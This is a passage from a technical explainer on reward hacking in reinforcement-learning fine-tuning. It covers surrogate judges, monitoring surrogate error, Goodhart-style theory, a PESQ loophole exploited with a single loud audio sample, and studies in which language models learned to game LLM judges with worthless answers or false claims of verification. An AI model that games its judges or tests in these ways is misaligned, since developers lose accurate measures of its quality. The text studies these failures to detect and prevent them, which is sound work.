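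For each prompt, the generator produces 24 images and the judge scores them. The training program splits the images into those that scored above the group's average and those that scored below it, then trains the surrogate to rank the higher-scoring set above the other. It weights each image by the size of its GRPO advantage, so images close to the average count little. The generator then trains on the surrogate's gradient, with a KL penalty, and the cycle repeats.

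The surrogate is itself a diffusion model. It scores an image by how much more probable the image is under the surrogate than under a slowly updated copy of the surrogate. It can also score the unfinished image after each of the generator's four steps, because the generator adds no new randomness during these steps. Each unfinished image therefore leads to exactly one final image and can take that image's score.

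The judge still scores every batch, so using a surrogate doesn't save any judge calls compared with GRPO, but it does provide a gradient for every part of the image. Luo and colleagues also tried supplementing the generator's usual training with a loss that uses only the scores. The images became blurry, and performance declined later in the run.

TDM-R1 raised a four-step generator's GenEval score from 61% to 92%. The model that generator was derived from scores 63%, even though it runs its network 80 times per image. Two score-only methods raised that slower model's score to 95% and 97%. The TDM-R1 result therefore shows that a surrogate can work on a fast generator that score-only methods handle badly, but not that surrogates beat score-function training in general.

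To look for exploitation, Luo and colleagues used five automatic scorers that played no part in training. Higher is better for all of them.

| Scorer | Before | Trained on GenEval | Trained on text rendering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 5.41 | 5.42 | 5.45 |
| DeQA (visible defects) | 4.05 | 4.07 | 4.11 |
| ImageReward (human preference) | 0.99 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| PickScore (human preference) | 22.36 | 22.39 | 22.62 |
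| UnifiedReward (human preference) | 3.30 | 3.55 | 3.51 |

None of them fell, so the generator didn't get its higher GenEval score by making images that these scorers rate lower. The generator may also have made real progress in following instructions, since training on text rendering raised the GenEval score from 61% to 67%, and training on GenEval raised the accuracy of rendered text from 55% to 59%.

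Still, the five scorers are a weak test of whether the generator exploits GenEval's errors. They mostly rate appearance and general fit to the prompt, and Luo and colleagues ran them on a different set of prompts. If the generator had learned to draw shapes that GenEval's software wrongly counts as a fourth apple, the other scores would not reveal it. Even if the scorers were run on the apple prompts, they might not count the apples. Having people or a different object detector examine the images made for GenEval's prompts would be a more direct check, but the paper reports no human ratings.

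Luo and colleagues also compared their surrogate with a fixed one from an earlier training run. With the fixed surrogate, the judge's score rose more slowly and ended lower. This supports refitting, but the fixed surrogate had been trained on a different generator's images, which may explain part of the difference.

### LaSRO's pretrained surrogate

In *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024) do more of the work before training the policy. Their method, LaSRO, is for generators that need only one or two steps. In a two-step generator, the second step is deterministic and has no log-probability, so a score-function estimator can adjust only the first.

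LaSRO's surrogate works on latents, the compressed form of an image that a decoder later turns into pixels. The gradient therefore doesn't have to pass through the decoder, which saves time and memory. Before the generator's training begins, the surrogate learns from pairs of latents. The judge scores the decoded images, and the surrogate minimises

−log sigmoid(S(better) − S(worse))

With ImageReward as the judge, this pretraining took 30,000 steps, or about 12 hours on eight H100 processors. For two other judges, Jia and colleagues started from the finished surrogate and trained it for another 2,000 or 10,000 steps.

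LaSRO keeps updating its surrogate while the generator trains, unlike *Relational Surrogate Loss Learning*, which keeps its surrogate fixed. With ImageReward as the judge, LaSRO alternates one surrogate update with one generator update. It needed 20 surrogate updates for every 10 generator updates with a judge based on yes/no questions about the objects in the image, and 50 for every 10 with a judge that compares a caption of the image with the prompt. The main difference from TDM-R1 is therefore that LaSRO's surrogate already imitates the judge when the generator begins to train, whereas TDM-R1 trains its surrogate alongside the generator from the start.

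On new prompts, LaSRO raised the two-step generator's ImageReward score from 0.78 to 1.00, while the best of three score-only methods reached 0.84. LaSRO also beat a version that used ImageReward's own gradient, which is available because ImageReward is a neural network. A smooth surrogate may be easier to optimize against than the original judge. As in Nel's experiment, though, the judge used in training also scored the results, so the images may not look better to people.

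### Monitoring surrogate error

Developers who train against a surrogate have to collect the judge's scores to refit it, so they can measure its error with almost no extra work by comparing its scores with the judge's. They need to do this before the surrogate trains on the new outputs, because afterwards it may have memorised them, which would make the error look too small.

1. At regular intervals, sample a few hundred fresh outputs from the current policy.
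2. Score each one with the surrogate and with the real judge, including its actual cut-off.
3. Plot the average of S, the average of J and the average of S − J over the course of training.
4. Add the outputs and the judge's scores to the stored examples, and refit the surrogate on a mixture of new and old ones.

The typical warning sign is an average gap S − J, the surrogate's score minus the judge's, that keeps rising, because the policy moves towards outputs with high surrogate scores, including some that the surrogate overrates. Suppose the surrogate's average score rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while the judge's rises from 0.58 to 0.62. The gap has grown from 0.02 to 0.18, so 0.16 of the apparent 0.20 gain is surrogate error. If S − J has a standard deviation of 0.4, then 400 outputs are enough to detect this, since they measure the average gap to within about 0.04 at two standard errors.

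A smoothed rule can have a gap between S and J from the start. If every text has 90 words, the length surrogate at T = 5 averages 0.88 and the filter averages 1, so the useful measure is the change in the gap. A surrogate trained by ranking has no fixed scale, so S − J is meaningless for it. Developers can instead take pairs of outputs that the judge scores differently and plot how often the surrogate puts them in the same order as the judge, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

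| Surrogate's average | Judge's average | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising about as fast | The surrogate follows the judge | Continue |
| Rising | Flat or falling | The policy is exploiting surrogate error | Refit, or return to an earlier policy |
| Flat | Flat | Slopes are too small or point the wrong way | Raise T, add a gradient penalty or widen the surrogate's training data |

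Refitting reduces only surrogate error, and it may not do even that if the policy changes faster than the surrogate learns. Patel improved on the earlier edit-distance results by leaving out training samples that the surrogate approximated poorly, and developers could similarly skip outputs on which S and J differ widely. If the gap between S and J reopens soon after every refit, developers should stop, keep the policy with the highest average score from the real judge, and consider a score-function estimator, which has no surrogate to exploit.

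## Why an exact gradient still leads to the judge's errors

A better estimator can remove noise and surrogate error but not judge error, because the gradient is calculated without using the intended quality Q. Even the exact gradient of the judge's score J can therefore lead the policy towards outputs that the judge overrates.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a policy can give three answers to a question.

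| Answer | Judge's score J | Intended quality Q | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| B, wrong | 0 | 0 | 94% |
| C, wrong | 1 | 0 | 5% |

C is an output that the judge wrongly accepts, such as a program that passes the unit tests only because it contains their expected results. Whether accepting an output is wrong depends on what people want from it. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the goal is valid reasoning, a judge is wrong to accept a correct final answer reached through flawed steps.

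The policy has one logit per answer, and training follows the exact gradient of the expected score in infinitely small steps. Each logit then changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage over the average score. The average score is pA + pC = 1 − pB, so the rates are

A: pA · pB  B: −pB(1 − pB)  C: pC · pB

At the start, A's logit rises at a rate of 0.0094 and C's at 0.047. Both answers have the same score, but the policy gives C five times as often as A, so raising C's logit adds more to the average score. C's lead over A then keeps growing.

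One quantity stays constant throughout the training:

pA² · pC² / ((pC − pA)³ · pB) ≈ 0.00416

To check this, let m be the probability-weighted average of the three logit rates. Then log pA changes at pA·pB − m, log pC at pC·pB − m, log(pC − pA) at pB(1 − pB) − m, and log pB at −pB(1 − pB) − m. Multiplying these rates by 2, 2, −3 and −1, in that order, and adding them gives zero. We can therefore calculate all three probabilities for any value of the judge's average score without simulating the training.

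| Judge's average score | A, correct | B, wrong | C, wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.0% | 94% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 80% | 18.0% |
| 55% | 2.9% | 45% | 52.1% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 20% | 77.6% |
| 99% | 0.6% | 1% | 98.4% |

The judge's score keeps rising, but the probability of the correct answer peaks at about 2.9% and then falls below its starting value. With further training, it approaches zero.

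### Why a good first step doesn't settle the outcome

At the start, the gradients of J and Q have a cosine of about 0.59, so following the judge's gradient makes the correct answer more likely, and a developer who tested the gradient only then would find nothing wrong. The cosine falls to zero when the judge's score is about 55%, and to about −0.30 at 80%, where following the judge's gradient makes the correct answer less likely.

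Training against the same judge can also lead to the correct answer. If the policy starts with A at 30%, B at 69% and C at 1%, A has 98.8% and C has 0.2% by the time the judge's score reaches 99%. In this example, the accepted answer that starts out more likely always ends up with most of the probability.

The outcome also depends on which numbers the training adjusts. The table compares three ways of raising the judge's score to 99% from the original starting point.

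| Method | A, correct | C, wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient ascent on the logits | 0.6% | 98.4% |
| Best policy under a KL penalty (α ≈ 0.14) | 16.5% | 82.5% |
| Steepest ascent on the probabilities themselves | 47.5% | 51.5% |

The KL-penalised optimum keeps the original ratio of 1 to 5 between the accepted answers, and steepest ascent on the probabilities adds the same amount to both. The judge's score is the same in all three cases, so it is no reason to prefer one. A real language model changes its logits through shared parameters, so none of these rows describes it exactly.

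The example also shows the limits of Youden's index, the acceptance rate of correct answers minus that of wrong ones. Rad and colleagues advise developers to measure it early, and expect training to help if it is positive. Here it starts at 0.95, because the judge accepts every correct answer and only about 5% of the wrong ones. It is still 0.46 when the correct answer begins to decline, and it ends at 0.01. Their theory assumes random errors at fixed rates, but in the example the policy raises the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers by moving from B to C.

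Egashira and colleagues observed similar behaviour in real models, which they trained to add and subtract decimal numbers. In one experiment, the judge accepted all correct answers and any answer containing the word "python". The models learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result, and their accuracy fell to almost zero. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly put it in front of correct working, and accuracy rose but levelled off below the accuracy reached with normal training. The damage therefore depends partly on what the policy learns along with the exploit.

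### When a judge can be exploited at all

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a general definition. A judge is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

average J(π) < average J(π′), but average Q(π) > average Q(π′)

The first and last rows of the training table above are such a pair.

They prove that if policies can vary freely, a judge is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as intended quality does, except in the uninteresting case where J or Q has the same average for every policy. With the three answers, for example, moving one percentage point of probability from A to C and another from B to C raises the judge's average by one point and lowers the average quality by one. Because both averages are linear in the probabilities, some move will always raise the judge's average and lower the quality unless the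 two averages rank every policy identically.

The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, and a total score that is the sum of the scores for each step. It also assumes that the set of possible policies contains at least one policy that stays in the set after any small enough change to its probabilities. Restricting the set to policies that the judge scores highly doesn't avoid the problem, because the smaller set still allows such changes.

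The last assumption fails for a real language model, which has far more possible outputs than parameters and so can't adjust every probability independently. An argument in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) carries over more easily. The paper mainly studies policies that exploit errors in a learned simulation, but it treats hackable judges in the same framework. If a small change to the policy raises one average and lowers the other, the policies before and after the change form a hackable pair. The same reasoning works for a network's parameters. Such a change exists wherever the gradients of J and Q are nonzero and point in different directions, even if their cosine is 0.99.

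The situation is better if there are only finitely many policies to compare. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A judge that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom, but nothing for the kitchen, never reverses the ranking of two fixed cleaning plans. It can reverse the ranking if the robot is allowed to act at random. Cleaning only the bedroom scores 1 and is worth 1. Cleaning the attic and kitchen 90% of the time, and nothing otherwise, scores 0.9 on average but is worth 1.8.

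Skalse and colleagues state that every finite set of policies has some imperfect judge that is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this theorem, which fails if the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line. Even when the theorem holds, it only guarantees that an unhackable judge exists, so developers who choose among a few finished models can't conclude that theirs is unhackable.

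A judge can also be hackable without being hacked during training. Skalse and colleagues note that their definition of hackability counts pairs of policies that training may never reach, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement for an unhackable judge too restrictive. Some natural blind spots remain stable during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* used real unit tests that accept some wrong programs, and found that the share of wrong acceptances didn't grow on average. Still, close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs.

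### How quality rises and then falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) estimated how often optimisation first helps and then hurts. They used small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross, and judges that mixed the true reward with a random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 results. These environments are much simpler than language, so the percentage can't be carried over to language models.

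Their explanation is geometric. If we describe each policy by how often it takes each action, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Steepest ascent on the judge's score moves in a straight line until it reaches a face, then turns to follow that face. If the angle between the judge's score and the true reward is below 90 degrees, the original direction almost always improves the true reward, but the direction after a turn may not.

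Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove that without restraints on optimisation, the policy with the highest expected reward produces only the single highest-scoring image for each prompt. They conclude that reward hacking is inevitable, even without flaws in the reward. However, they use the term for a loss of diversity, which also occurs with a perfect judge. This loss is exploitation in the sense used here only if the judge overrates that image. A yes/no judge usually accepts many outputs, so the optimum is not unique.

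The classic measurements on language models come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The experiments used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. Its labels served to train other reward models, which then acted as judges. As policies moved away from the starting model, the judge's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

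gain in gold score = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b are fitted to the data. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the gain peaks at 1.8 when the KL is about 20 and falls to zero when the KL is about 148. The formula always gives a gain at first, because log d is very negative when d is small, so it can't describe a judge that misleads the policy from the first step.

The same pattern appeared with best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and keeps the one the judge scores highest. This method uses no gradient, so exploitation doesn't require one. Larger policies gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but the gap between the judge's score and the gold score was similar. A KL penalty raised the judge's score at a given KL divergence without measurably improving the gold score.

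Those results are from 2022, and the gold standard was itself a model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

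Not all judge errors have this effect. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies them by how they change the speed at which intended quality improves.

| Judge's error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Wrong score for an output, but below the policy's starting average | Usually harmless |
| Wrong score for an output that the starting policy hardly ever produces | Harmless for a limited time |
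| Low score for a mediocre output that is likelier than the best one | Can speed up improvement |
| Middling score for a bad output that is likelier than the best one | Can slow improvement |
| Higher score for a bad output than for the best one | Can make the policy settle on the bad output |

The analysis assumes a single prompt, exact gradients, infinitely small steps, and logits that are linear in fixed features of the outputs. The main theorem also assumes that raising one output's logit leaves the other outputs' logits unchanged. The three-answer example satisfies all these conditions.

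An output that scores below average has a negative advantage, which lowers its logit. The average score never falls during exact training, so the output's advantage stays negative. If the average starts at 0.5, it therefore makes little difference whether the judge scores a bad answer at 0.1 or 0.2. A below-average score does matter when the output is actually the best one, because the policy then learns to avoid it.

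The guarantee covers only extremely unlikely outputs, and fewer of them as training continues. Suppose the error in the score is at most 1, the features have length 1, and the resulting policy is allowed to differ by at most one percentage point from one trained without the error. After one unit of training time, the guarantee covers only outputs with a starting probability below about one in a million. Each further unit lowers this limit by a factor of about 22,000. Training takes tens of units in the three-answer example, where C would eventually win even from a tiny starting probability, as long as A's was smaller.

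A judge's errors can help by keeping the policy from getting stuck on mediocre outputs. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best output scored 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The mediocre output was more likely than the best one at the start, so the policy concentrated on it and almost stopped learning. When the judge wrongly scored the mediocre output −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. By the theorem, the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough. But the proven ratio between the training times without and with the error grows slowly, and is only about 3, ignoring constants, when the best output has a probability of one in a million.

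Answer C falls between the two harmful categories because it gets exactly the same score as A. If the judge scored C slightly lower, the policy might stay near C for a long time, but training would eventually push it toward A. With a tie, which is normal for a yes/no judge, training doesn't push it toward A.

Shang and colleagues also tested whether the theory helps in practice. Reward models are usually evaluated by counting how often they rank a better output above a worse one. Shang and colleagues excluded errors where every worse output scored below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted more accurately which of 13 reward models would improve a language model most. But its correlation with the actual improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so it is a poor basis for choosing a judge. The main tests used another reward model as a proxy for intended quality.

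The theory was more useful for deciding whether to give partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. When one was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each instruction followed could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only answers that followed both could teach the model both. If the two were about equally easy, either reward tended to work.

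### A speech metric that separates the two errors

*The PESQetarian* (de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues, 2024) measured surrogate error and judge error in the same experiment on removing noise from speech. The judge was PESQ, the speech-quality formula that MetricGAN also optimised. The surrogate was torch-pesq, a differentiable copy that leaves out one alignment step and simplifies another. Listeners assessed the quality that PESQ is meant to measure, and POLQA, its official successor, served as a reference judge.

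They trained the same kind of network twice, once to imitate clean recordings and once to maximise the copy's score.

| Recordings | PESQ | POLQA | Words a speech recogniser got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.3% |
| Network trained to imitate clean speech | 2.78 | 3.87 | 7.6% |
| Network trained on the copy of PESQ | 3.82 | 1.46 | 8.5% |

A PESQ of 3.82 would have counted as state of the art. But when ten audio experts rated ten recordings in a blind test, they ranked this network's output last, below the noisy input. The output contained high-pitched artefacts. The recogniser still recognised the speech almost as accurately as before, so a check for intelligibility alone would have missed the problem.

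To find out whether the network was responsible, de Oliveira and colleagues removed it and adjusted the audio samples of six noisy recordings directly, following the copy's gradient for 25,000 steps.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of PESQ (surrogate) | 1.89 | 4.40 | +2.51 |
| PESQ (judge) | 1.91 | 3.76 | +1.85 |
| POLQA (reference judge) | 3.46 | 2.73 | −0.73 |

About three quarters of the surrogate's gain carried over to real PESQ, so the gradient worked. The remaining 0.66 is surrogate error, and the fall in POLQA while PESQ rose points to judge error. A developer who compared only the surrogate with the judge would have seen both rise and might have continued training. Six recordings are a small sample and POLQA is also only a formula, but de Oliveira and colleagues heard distortion and amplified noise in the results.

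Surrogate error became more visible late in the optimisation. For some recordings, real PESQ began to fall while the copy's score was still improving.

De Oliveira and colleagues found a specific flaw in PESQ by training a network to maximise both distortion and the copy's score. The network learned to put a very loud click at the start of each recording. They then tried the click without a network, by replacing the first audio sample of each noisy file with the number 666. This raised the average PESQ from 1.97 to 3.46, enough for fourth place on a public leaderboard in June 2024. Because the network was rewarded for distortion, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would find the click.

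The trick works because PESQ first matches the loudness of the two recordings using the sum of their squared samples. Audio samples normally lie between −1 and 1, so the square of 666, about 444,000, exceeds the sum of all the other squares in a short recording. PESQ then miscalculates the speech's level and greatly underestimates the noise. The click itself doesn't count in the later comparison, because that step multiplies the first sample by zero.

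De Oliveira and colleagues patched the copy by replacing the sum with the 85th percentile of the squared samples, multiplied by the number of samples. A single extreme value barely affects a percentile, so the click no longer worked. On ordinary test recordings, the patched copy's scores still had a correlation of 0.973 with real PESQ.

On recordings with a click, the patch makes the copy less faithful to PESQ but brings it closer to what listeners want. The copy's surrogate error on these recordings is negative and offsets the judge's positive error, so the most accurate copy of a judge is not always the best one to train on. The patch closes only this loophole, and the network with the high-pitched artefacts had exploited a different one.

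## Whether the estimator changes which errors are exploited

A better estimator won't prevent exploitation, since the judge's errors can mislead even an exact gradient, but the choice of estimator might affect which errors the policy exploits. A score-function estimator can reinforce a flawed output only after the policy has produced it. A pathwise gradient follows the slope of the judge's score, which can point towards outputs that the policy has never produced. Experiments with language models support this account of score-function training. The evidence on pathwise training comes mostly from image generators and is weaker, because pathwise training is much faster and few comparisons control for the difference in speed.

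### What each estimator can reach

REINFORCE uses only sampled outputs, so an output the policy hasn't produced contributes nothing to the gradient estimate. Suppose one answer in a million exploits the judge. In 300 steps with 256 answers each, the policy writes 76,800 answers, so the chance that the exploit appears at least once is about 7%. Rewarding other answers may still make the exploit more likely if it resembles them, because the same parameters produce both, but the judge's score for the exploit doesn't affect this.

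A pathwise gradient contains information about unsampled outputs. In the film-review example, it made "superb" more likely although the policy had sampled "fine". This follows from the formulas, but the claim that pathwise training exploits more errors in practice, or different ones, is only an inference.

The contrast is less sharp for images. Because an image can change gradually, training with either estimator can reach a flaw that consists of many tiny changes, though the pathwise gradient reaches it much sooner. Suppose an image is a list of 16,384 numbers, and the judge's score rises by 0.1 for each unit added to any of them. Raising every number by 0.01 then raises the score by 16.4. Moving each number up or down by 0.01 at random typically changes the score by only 0.13, and the policy would practically never raise every number by chance. A score-function estimator can still move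 the policy in that direction, because samples with slightly more increases than decreases score slightly higher. But with 64 samples and a good baseline, its estimate has a cosine of only about 0.06 with the exact gradient, while the pathwise gradient is exact after one image.

The two kinds of training also share a goal. Uehara and colleagues' formula for the best policy under a KL penalty depends on the starting model, the judge's scores and the strength of the penalty, but not on the estimator. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that many score-only and gradient-based methods for training image generators estimate the same underlying gradient, with different bias and variance. If both estimates were exact, both kinds of training would exploit the same errors in the judge, so any difference must come from noise, bias or how far the training gets.

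### Which flaw a sampled policy finds first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether developers can predict, before a GRPO run starts, which exploit will appear first. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on maths problems with whole-number answers. The only reward was a language-model judge's verdict, with no KL penalty. They used seven judges and 14 patterns of worthless answer, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". *From Accuracy to Robustness* and *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* had already reported that some judges accept such answers.

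Their prediction rests on exposure, which combines how often the policy produces a pattern with how often the judge accepts it:

exposure per step = answers per step × share showing the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

They submitted each pattern as the answer to 471 problems to measure the judge's acceptance rate, also called its false-positive rate. They also sampled 4,000 answers from the policy before training to measure how often it produces each pattern.

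The untrained policy almost never produced these patterns. Only 19 of its 174,760 answers matched any of them, so even a judge that accepted them all would have rewarded them fewer than 0.03 times per step. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three starting policies so that a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

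A pattern counted as exploited if the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. Ranking patterns by the judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first exploited pattern in 6 of the 12 runs, and ranking them only by how often the policy produced them identified it in 2.

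Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions for ten more runs before training. In six of them they planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. One of these runs shows how the calculation works. The policy boasted that its "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer in 2.13% of cases, and the judge accepted this 61% of the time:

256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 rewarded answers per step

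The policy claimed in 0.59% of cases that known theorems proved the answer, and the judge accepted this 90% of the time, which gives an exposure of about 1.4. Someone who had audited only the judge would have expected the claim about theorems to spread first. Exposure predicted that the policy would exploit the boast first, and it did. From the earlier runs, Lyu and colleagues had predicted that this would happen around step 82, with a 90% range of 44 to 153, and it happened at step 60.

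In the other four runs, a rule rejected one pattern, as a developer might do after discovering a flaw.

| Runs | With exploitation | Exposure right | Acceptance rate alone right | Frequency alone right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs | 12 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Two planted patterns | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| One pattern blocked | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The main runs give the fairest comparison, because Lyu and colleagues chose the other settings so that exposure would disagree with one of the simpler measures. The acceptance rate also does better than the table suggests when the task is instead to predict whether the policy will exploit a pattern at all. When an exploited pattern was paired with an unexploited one in the 24 runs with the four main judges, the exploited pattern had the higher exposure in 97% of pairs and the higher acceptance rate in 94%.

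A judge's accuracy on normal answers, by contrast, did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. One judge classified 97.9% of the policy's normal answers correctly, compared with 93.3% for the model it was derived from. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one run. The more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. A newer and larger judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, also accepted "{" on 85% of problems, though it rejected almost all the other patterns.

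These results fit the idea that score-function training has to sample a flaw before reinforcing it, and they show that one sample isn't enough. In the main runs, a pattern received between 234 and 804 rewards before it counted as exploited. Patterns with higher exposure reached that point sooner.

### Hard prompts and later takeovers

Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. With planted patterns, it occurred in 12 of the 21 runs on hard prompts and in none of the 12 runs on easy prompts, even though some patterns on the easy prompts had an exposure as high as 9.4.

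Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the way GRPO compares answers within a group. Most honest answers to a hard prompt fail, so an accepted exploit gets about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on an easy prompt. Without the division by the standard deviation, the ratio would still be about 2.2. A pattern also has to be accepted more often than the average answer to gain any advantage. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers to hard prompts, so a pattern accepted 61% of the time was far above average. On easy prompts they accepted 61% to 67% of all answers, so the same pattern gained nothing. However, the hard and easy prompts came partly from different collections, which could explain some of the difference.

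The same comparison explains the one wrong prediction. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so the pattern earned hardly any advantage.

Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In six runs, a second pattern spread later, and in each case the judge accepted it more often than the first. Three of these runs were among the six with two planted patterns. In those three, the second pattern started with an exposure of only 0.9 to 1.5 and replaced the first by step 300. Once one exploit fills most of the policy's answers, the average score is close to that exploit's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still gain. In the earlier three-answer example, the judge scored both accepted answers equally, so the more frequent one kept its lead. When acceptance rates differ, the alternative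 can overtake the early leader if the policy still produces it.

Blocking the exploit that had previously spread first didn't help for long either. In the two runs where the rule rejected it, another took over only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had.

The planting limits how far the results apply to ordinary training. Three control runs without planted patterns, against the judge that was easiest to fool, showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Planting isn't always necessary, though. Lyu and colleagues note that *From Accuracy to Robustness* observed exploitation in its own training against one of the same judges. The detectors covered only the 14 known patterns, so the study can't show whether a larger policy would invent others. All 12 main runs with exploitation started from three fine-tuned versions of one small model, so they are less independent than their number suggests.

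### Two ways to train an image generator

Lyu and colleagues didn't run any pathwise training, and their judges return only verdicts. Image generators are the best case for comparison, because researchers train them both with and without pathwise gradients, often against the same judge.

A diffusion generator might produce an image in 50 denoising steps. In policy-gradient training, the generator computes the mean of the next, slightly cleaner image at each step and adds a little random noise, so the training program can calculate the log-probability of the resulting image. After the last step, the judge scores the finished image, and the program multiplies the gradient of the summed log-probabilities by that score. DDPO is a widely used method of this kind, and some newer ones adapt GRPO.

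Reward backpropagation instead differentiates the judge's score with respect to the image and passes the gradient back through the denoising steps to the generator's parameters. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) introduced one such method, DRaFT, and AlignProp works similarly. Backpropagating through every step can make the gradient explode, so DRaFT-K uses only the last K steps, which gave substantially better results for the same amount of training. DRaFT-1 uses only the final step. ReFL, an earlier method, stops at a random late step, predicts the finished image from there and differentiates that prediction's score.

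Some researchers suspect that reward backpropagation is more prone to exploitation. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions an earlier paper's hypothesis that direct access to the judge's gradient is the cause, and Wang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the mouth clicks in *RRPO*. In one example, reported in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024), ReFL quickly raised the score from ImageReward, a model of human preferences, but learned to generate over-detailed images full of high-frequency noise. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) links such failures to sharp regions of the judge, where a small change in the image changes the score a lot.

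But policy-gradient training can exploit a judge too. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), GRPO trained an image generator against HPSv2, another preference model. The score kept rising, but from about step 160 the images became heavily over-saturated. The paper attributes this to GRPO's normalisation, which divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group. When all the images in a group score almost the same, this turns meaningless differences into large advantages. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* likewise found that reinforcement learning produced unrealistic images with many artefacts under a wide range of judges. These examples show that both kinds of training can exploit a judge, but they don't show which does so more at a given level of optimisation.

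### Equal steps, unequal scores

*Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets* (2024) compared several methods after at most 200 updates, with three random seeds each. The judge was a network that predicts how attractive people find an image. Diversity measures how much the images differ. FID is a distance between two collections of images, here those generated before and after training, so a high value means the generator has changed a lot.

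| Method | Uses the judge's gradient | Judge's score | Diversity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 5.83 | 35.9 | 216 |
| DDPO | No | 6.68 | 33.0 | 312 |
| ReFL | Yes | 9.53 | 8.2 | 1,765 |
| DRaFT-1 | Yes | 10.16 | 4.2 | 1,665 |
| DAG-DB | No | 7.73 | 15.9 | 595 |
| Residual DB | No | 7.20 | 19.4 | 1,065 |
| ∇-GFlowNet | Yes | 7.90 | 29.7 | 317 |

ReFL and DRaFT-1, which backpropagate the reward, lost most of their diversity, while DDPO lost little. This is consistent with the suspicion about reward backpropagation, but DDPO may have kept its diversity because it had barely begun to optimise. It raised the score by only 0.85 points, compared with 4.33 for DRaFT-1. Comparing methods after equal numbers of steps would make any faster method look more prone to exploitation, even if all of them went through the same stages.

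The last three rows compare GFlowNet methods, whose scores are more similar. These methods train a generator to produce images with probabilities that depend on their scores, rather than only to maximise the score. ∇-GFlowNet, the paper's own proposal, uses the judge's gradient. It scored slightly higher than DAG-DB while keeping almost twice the diversity and staying much closer to the starting model. It also did better than residual DB on all three measures, although residual DB's results varied widely between seeds.

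So using the judge's gradient doesn't by itself make a generator collapse. The method's objective seems to matter more, since ReFL and DRaFT-1 simply maximise the score. But the comparison is confounded. DAG-DB's target distribution ignores the starting model, and the learning rates and other settings also differed. ∇-GFlowNet also averages the judge's gradient over slightly noisy copies of each image, which may prevent it from following very sharp slopes. We also can't use diversity or FID to distinguish a harmless change of style from images that the judge overrates.

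### Comparing at the same score

*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) compares images from generators trained with AlignProp, which backpropagates the reward, and DDPO, which uses policy gradients, until their aesthetic scores were within 0.1 of 7. The paper describes both sets of images as repetitive in style, background and sunlight. In the equal-steps comparison, DDPO's average score never reached 7.

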